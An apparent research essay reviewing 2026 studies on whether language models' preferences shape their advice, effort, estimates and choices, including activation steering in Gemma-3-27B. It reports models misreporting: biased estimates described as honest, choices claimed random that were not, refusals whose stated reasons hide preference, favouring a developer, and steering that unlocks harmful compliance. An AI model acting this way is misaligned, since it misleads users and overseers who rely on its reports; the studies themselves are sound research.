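Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's stated choices, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. Some outcomes were policies, and others were numbers of lives saved among people of a given nationality or religion or animals of a given species. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

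The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and once for an outcome near the bottom. Three other language models judged which of the two entries was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

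Zhou and Ackerman also compared other pairs of prompts to check that the judges could detect differences in quality. The table leaves out ties.

| Comparison | Wins for the version named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
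| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made almost no difference. The high-utility side's win rate ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts, and no model did reliably better on any task. Outcomes further apart in utility didn't produce a larger difference, and letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't help. The interval is consistent with a real advantage of two or three points, but not with one close to the effect of asking for more effort.

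That effect also shows that the models were not already doing their best. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund, since they wrote worse entries when it was something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals.

The result for harmful outcomes makes it harder to claim that models' preferences never affect the quality of their work. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even a low-utility outcome saved a person's or an animal's life, so perhaps models respond to the difference between good and harmful outcomes but not to differences among good ones. However, models did no better when promised a high-utility outcome than when promised nothing, even when the outcome would have saved 1,000 lives. Training models not to assist harmful projects would explain this asymmetry, since it teaches them to hold back on those projects but not to try harder for a good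 cause.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Zhou and Ackerman followed up a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. That study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), measured how five unnamed leading models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then looked for effects of these preferences in separate conversations.

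When a user asked which of two recipients to give money to, the models' recommendations followed their own rankings almost exactly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The correlations are high partly because the questions are so similar. A model with a single ranking of recipients will use it whether it is asked which one it prefers or which one a user should support. The prompt also said that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. But those preferences still affect someone who donates on a chatbot's advice.

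All five models also refused to give advice more often when they ranked the recipients lower, and their explanations changed too. Three of them called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of their refusals for the recipients they ranked highest, but in 51% to 61% for those they ranked lowest, where they more often said that they had to remain neutral. A user who saw one such refusal could not tell that the model's ranking had made it more likely.

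The effects on performance were much smaller. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipient to 89.5% for its most preferred. One other model showed a small effect in the same direction, one showed the opposite, and two showed none.

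No effect appeared on longer tasks that required web research or hacking. But these tests covered only ten recipients on 53 research tasks and 16 hacking tasks, with five runs of each combination, so they could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in reading comprehension.

### Preferences that bias estimates

A preference can also affect the content of an answer. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user wanted the most accurate figure possible, but mentioned a bet. An estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. Most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause.

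In one example, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate of 40 million or less. According to the summary of its reasoning, it started at 54 million, then revised its assumptions to reach 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. It repeatedly described its estimates as honest. Qwen models were more open, and often wrote that they should aim for a number that would help the good cause.

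These answers don't track the truth, but approval-seeking isn't the cause, so training models not to flatter people might do nothing to prevent this kind of error.

In one test closer to ordinary use, a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its developer, Google. Betley and colleagues say that many of the biases they found were small.

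Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values in the giraffe and investment tests from the biased answers themselves, so those tests can't show whether separately measured preferences predict behaviour. In another experiment, which does test this, they first asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then in a new conversation asked them to break a tie between two activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models picked the activities they preferred more often than chance, even when they had a tool for choosing randomly. They mostly told the user that the choice was random.

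Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. The results may differ because completing a transfer directly benefits the recipient, while a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition that the model may not believe exists.

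### Changing a preference inside the network

All these studies measure whether preferences and behaviour are correlated, but a correlation could come from a common cause. Altering the network's activations is a more direct test of whether preferences affect behaviour. It also addresses whether a model uses the utilities it represents, which Mazeika and colleagues' probes left open.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran this test on Gemma-3-27B, using choices between tasks:

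1. They offered the model pairs of tasks, recorded which ones it chose to complete, and fitted a utility to each task.
2. They trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the fitted utilities.
3. They took the direction in the activations that the probe had found. In each new pair, they added a small amount of it to the activations for one task and subtracted the same amount from those for the other.

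The model chose a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on the sign of the change. Changes of the same size in a random direction had no effect. Changes along the original direction also controlled choices between a harmful task and a harmless one, and could make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. This is much better evidence than a probe alone that something like an internal ranking can drive a model's choices.

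The ranking depends on which character the model is playing, though. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, its preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the normal assistant's (−0.15). The probe they had trained on the assistant still weakly predicted the evil character's preferences (0.24), because its scores changed with the character. It rated harmless tasks above harmful ones for the assistant and did the reverse for the evil character. Adding the probe's direction also controlled the choices of six different characters. So the network seems to reuse some machinery to represent whatever the current character favours. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underlying the characters.

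The probe also gave different scores to true and false statements, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. It may be detecting something broader than preference, such as whether a text suits the current character. The causal test covers only one model, and it measured which task the model chose rather than how well the model did it. Adding the same direction to a promised outcome in Zhou and Ackerman's competition would show whether a stronger internal preference can improve a model's work.

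### Wrong goals and inconsistent mistakes

If an AI agent had a strong preference of its own, we might see it most clearly in long tasks, which give the agent many chances to act on it. But an agent can also fail at a long task because it loses track of what it is doing. By running the same task many times, we can sometimes tell whether a failure came from a preference or from losing track.

Suppose a café needs 100 litres of milk. One agent orders 120 litres every time, and another orders 80 litres half the time and 120 litres the other half. The average squared error is 400 for both agents, but it has different sources:

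average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The agent that always orders 120 litres has an average error of 20 litres and a variance of 0, while the other agent has an average error of 0 and a variance of 400. A hidden preference for the dairy's profits could explain why one agent always orders too much, but not why the other orders too little as often as too much.

A consistent error is still only weak evidence of a goal, because an agent that misreads the recipe the same way every time will also always order too much. The evidence would be stronger if the error changed direction when we changed who benefited, as the giraffe estimates did.

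Slama and colleagues' research and hacking tasks come closest to applying this test to longer work. If preferences had caused many of the failures, the models should have failed more often when success would help a recipient they disliked, but they didn't detectably do so. In Wang and colleagues' free-time sessions, weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and gave up early. That looks more like inconsistency than the pursuit of a wrong goal, though the sessions were limited to ten turns and are weak evidence about work that takes days.

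### What the preferences guide

Models' preferences appear to guide at least some of their behaviour. These preferences predict which work models take on and which charities they recommend, and changing their internal representation in Gemma changed its choices almost completely. Zhou and Ackerman's result is good evidence only that promising a model a preferred outcome does little to improve the quality of its writing.

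It seems more plausible that preferences guide some actions and not others. Their effects are clearest when the model selects or evaluates something, as when it picks a question or recommends a charity. They are weakest when the answer or the standard of good work is already fixed and the preference could only make the model try harder. People are often similar. A professional translator may have strong views about which charities deserve money but translate equally well for all of them.

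Another possibility, as Slama and colleagues suggest, is that training to be helpful hides preferences that would otherwise affect performance. An appeal for effort improved the models' work so much that this training can't have taught them to always do their best for the user. It might instead teach them to match their effort to what the user asks for, whoever benefits, which would fit the results on both effort and promised outcomes. Researchers could test this by repeating the competition with versions of one model that had received different amounts of the training. The idea would gain support if the promised outcomes had a larger effect on the versions with less training.

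The distinction matters for safety. If training only hides a model's preferences, they might reappear in situations the training didn't cover. If its preferences never affected its effort, a model that ranks nationalities unfairly may translate equally well for everyone, but we should still worry about its advice.

Even where preferences do guide behaviour, a single utility function may not. The studies measured preferences over different things, such as tasks, charities and leisure activities, and none showed that one scale of value explains all of a model's decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, describes a method that could help, which is to ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out how bad each possible mistake would have to be to justify that decision. Suppose a medical assistant recommends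 a scan when it puts the chance of a tumour at 10%, but not when it puts it at 5%. If it minimises expected loss, it must treat a missed tumour as between 9 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. We can then check whether the same range explains its decisions about other patients. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper found only moderate coherence.
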